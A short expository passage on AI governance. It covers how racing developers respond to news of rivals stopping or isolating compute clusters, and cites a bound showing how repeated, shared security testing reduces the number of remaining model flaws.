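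*Racing to Ruin* examines what happens when firms learn whether a rival has stopped, rather than how capable it is. If this news arrives too slowly, both firms may continue until disaster is certain. Faster news helps when they trust each other enough, but at intermediate levels of trust it can at first make matters worse, because each firm waits for proof that the other has stopped. Developers might likewise wait for proof that their rivals have isolated their clusters before isolating their own. An evaluator would therefore do better to confirm that a rival is keeping to a security rule than to reveal how advanced its models are.

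Evaluators could also help developers find flaws they have in common. Majumdar and Chavan prove that if each round of tests has at least a probability ε of finding each remaining flaw, and every repair lasts, the chance that any of N flaws remains after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)ᵗ. With 1,000 flaws and ε = 0.05, it takes 194 rounds to bring this limit below 5 per cent. If five developers have the same flaws, test independently and share everything they find, it takes 39 rounds. Sharing findings saves other developers from repeating the work, and it doesn't divert attacks to anyone.

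This calculation assumes a fixed list of flaws. When models gain new tools or can read longer documents, new kinds of attack become possible. Majumdar and Chavan show that testers may then eventually find and repair each flaw, even though some flaw is open at any time. An annual audit can therefore miss flaws that appear after the auditors leave, but an evaluator who stays inside the company could catch them.
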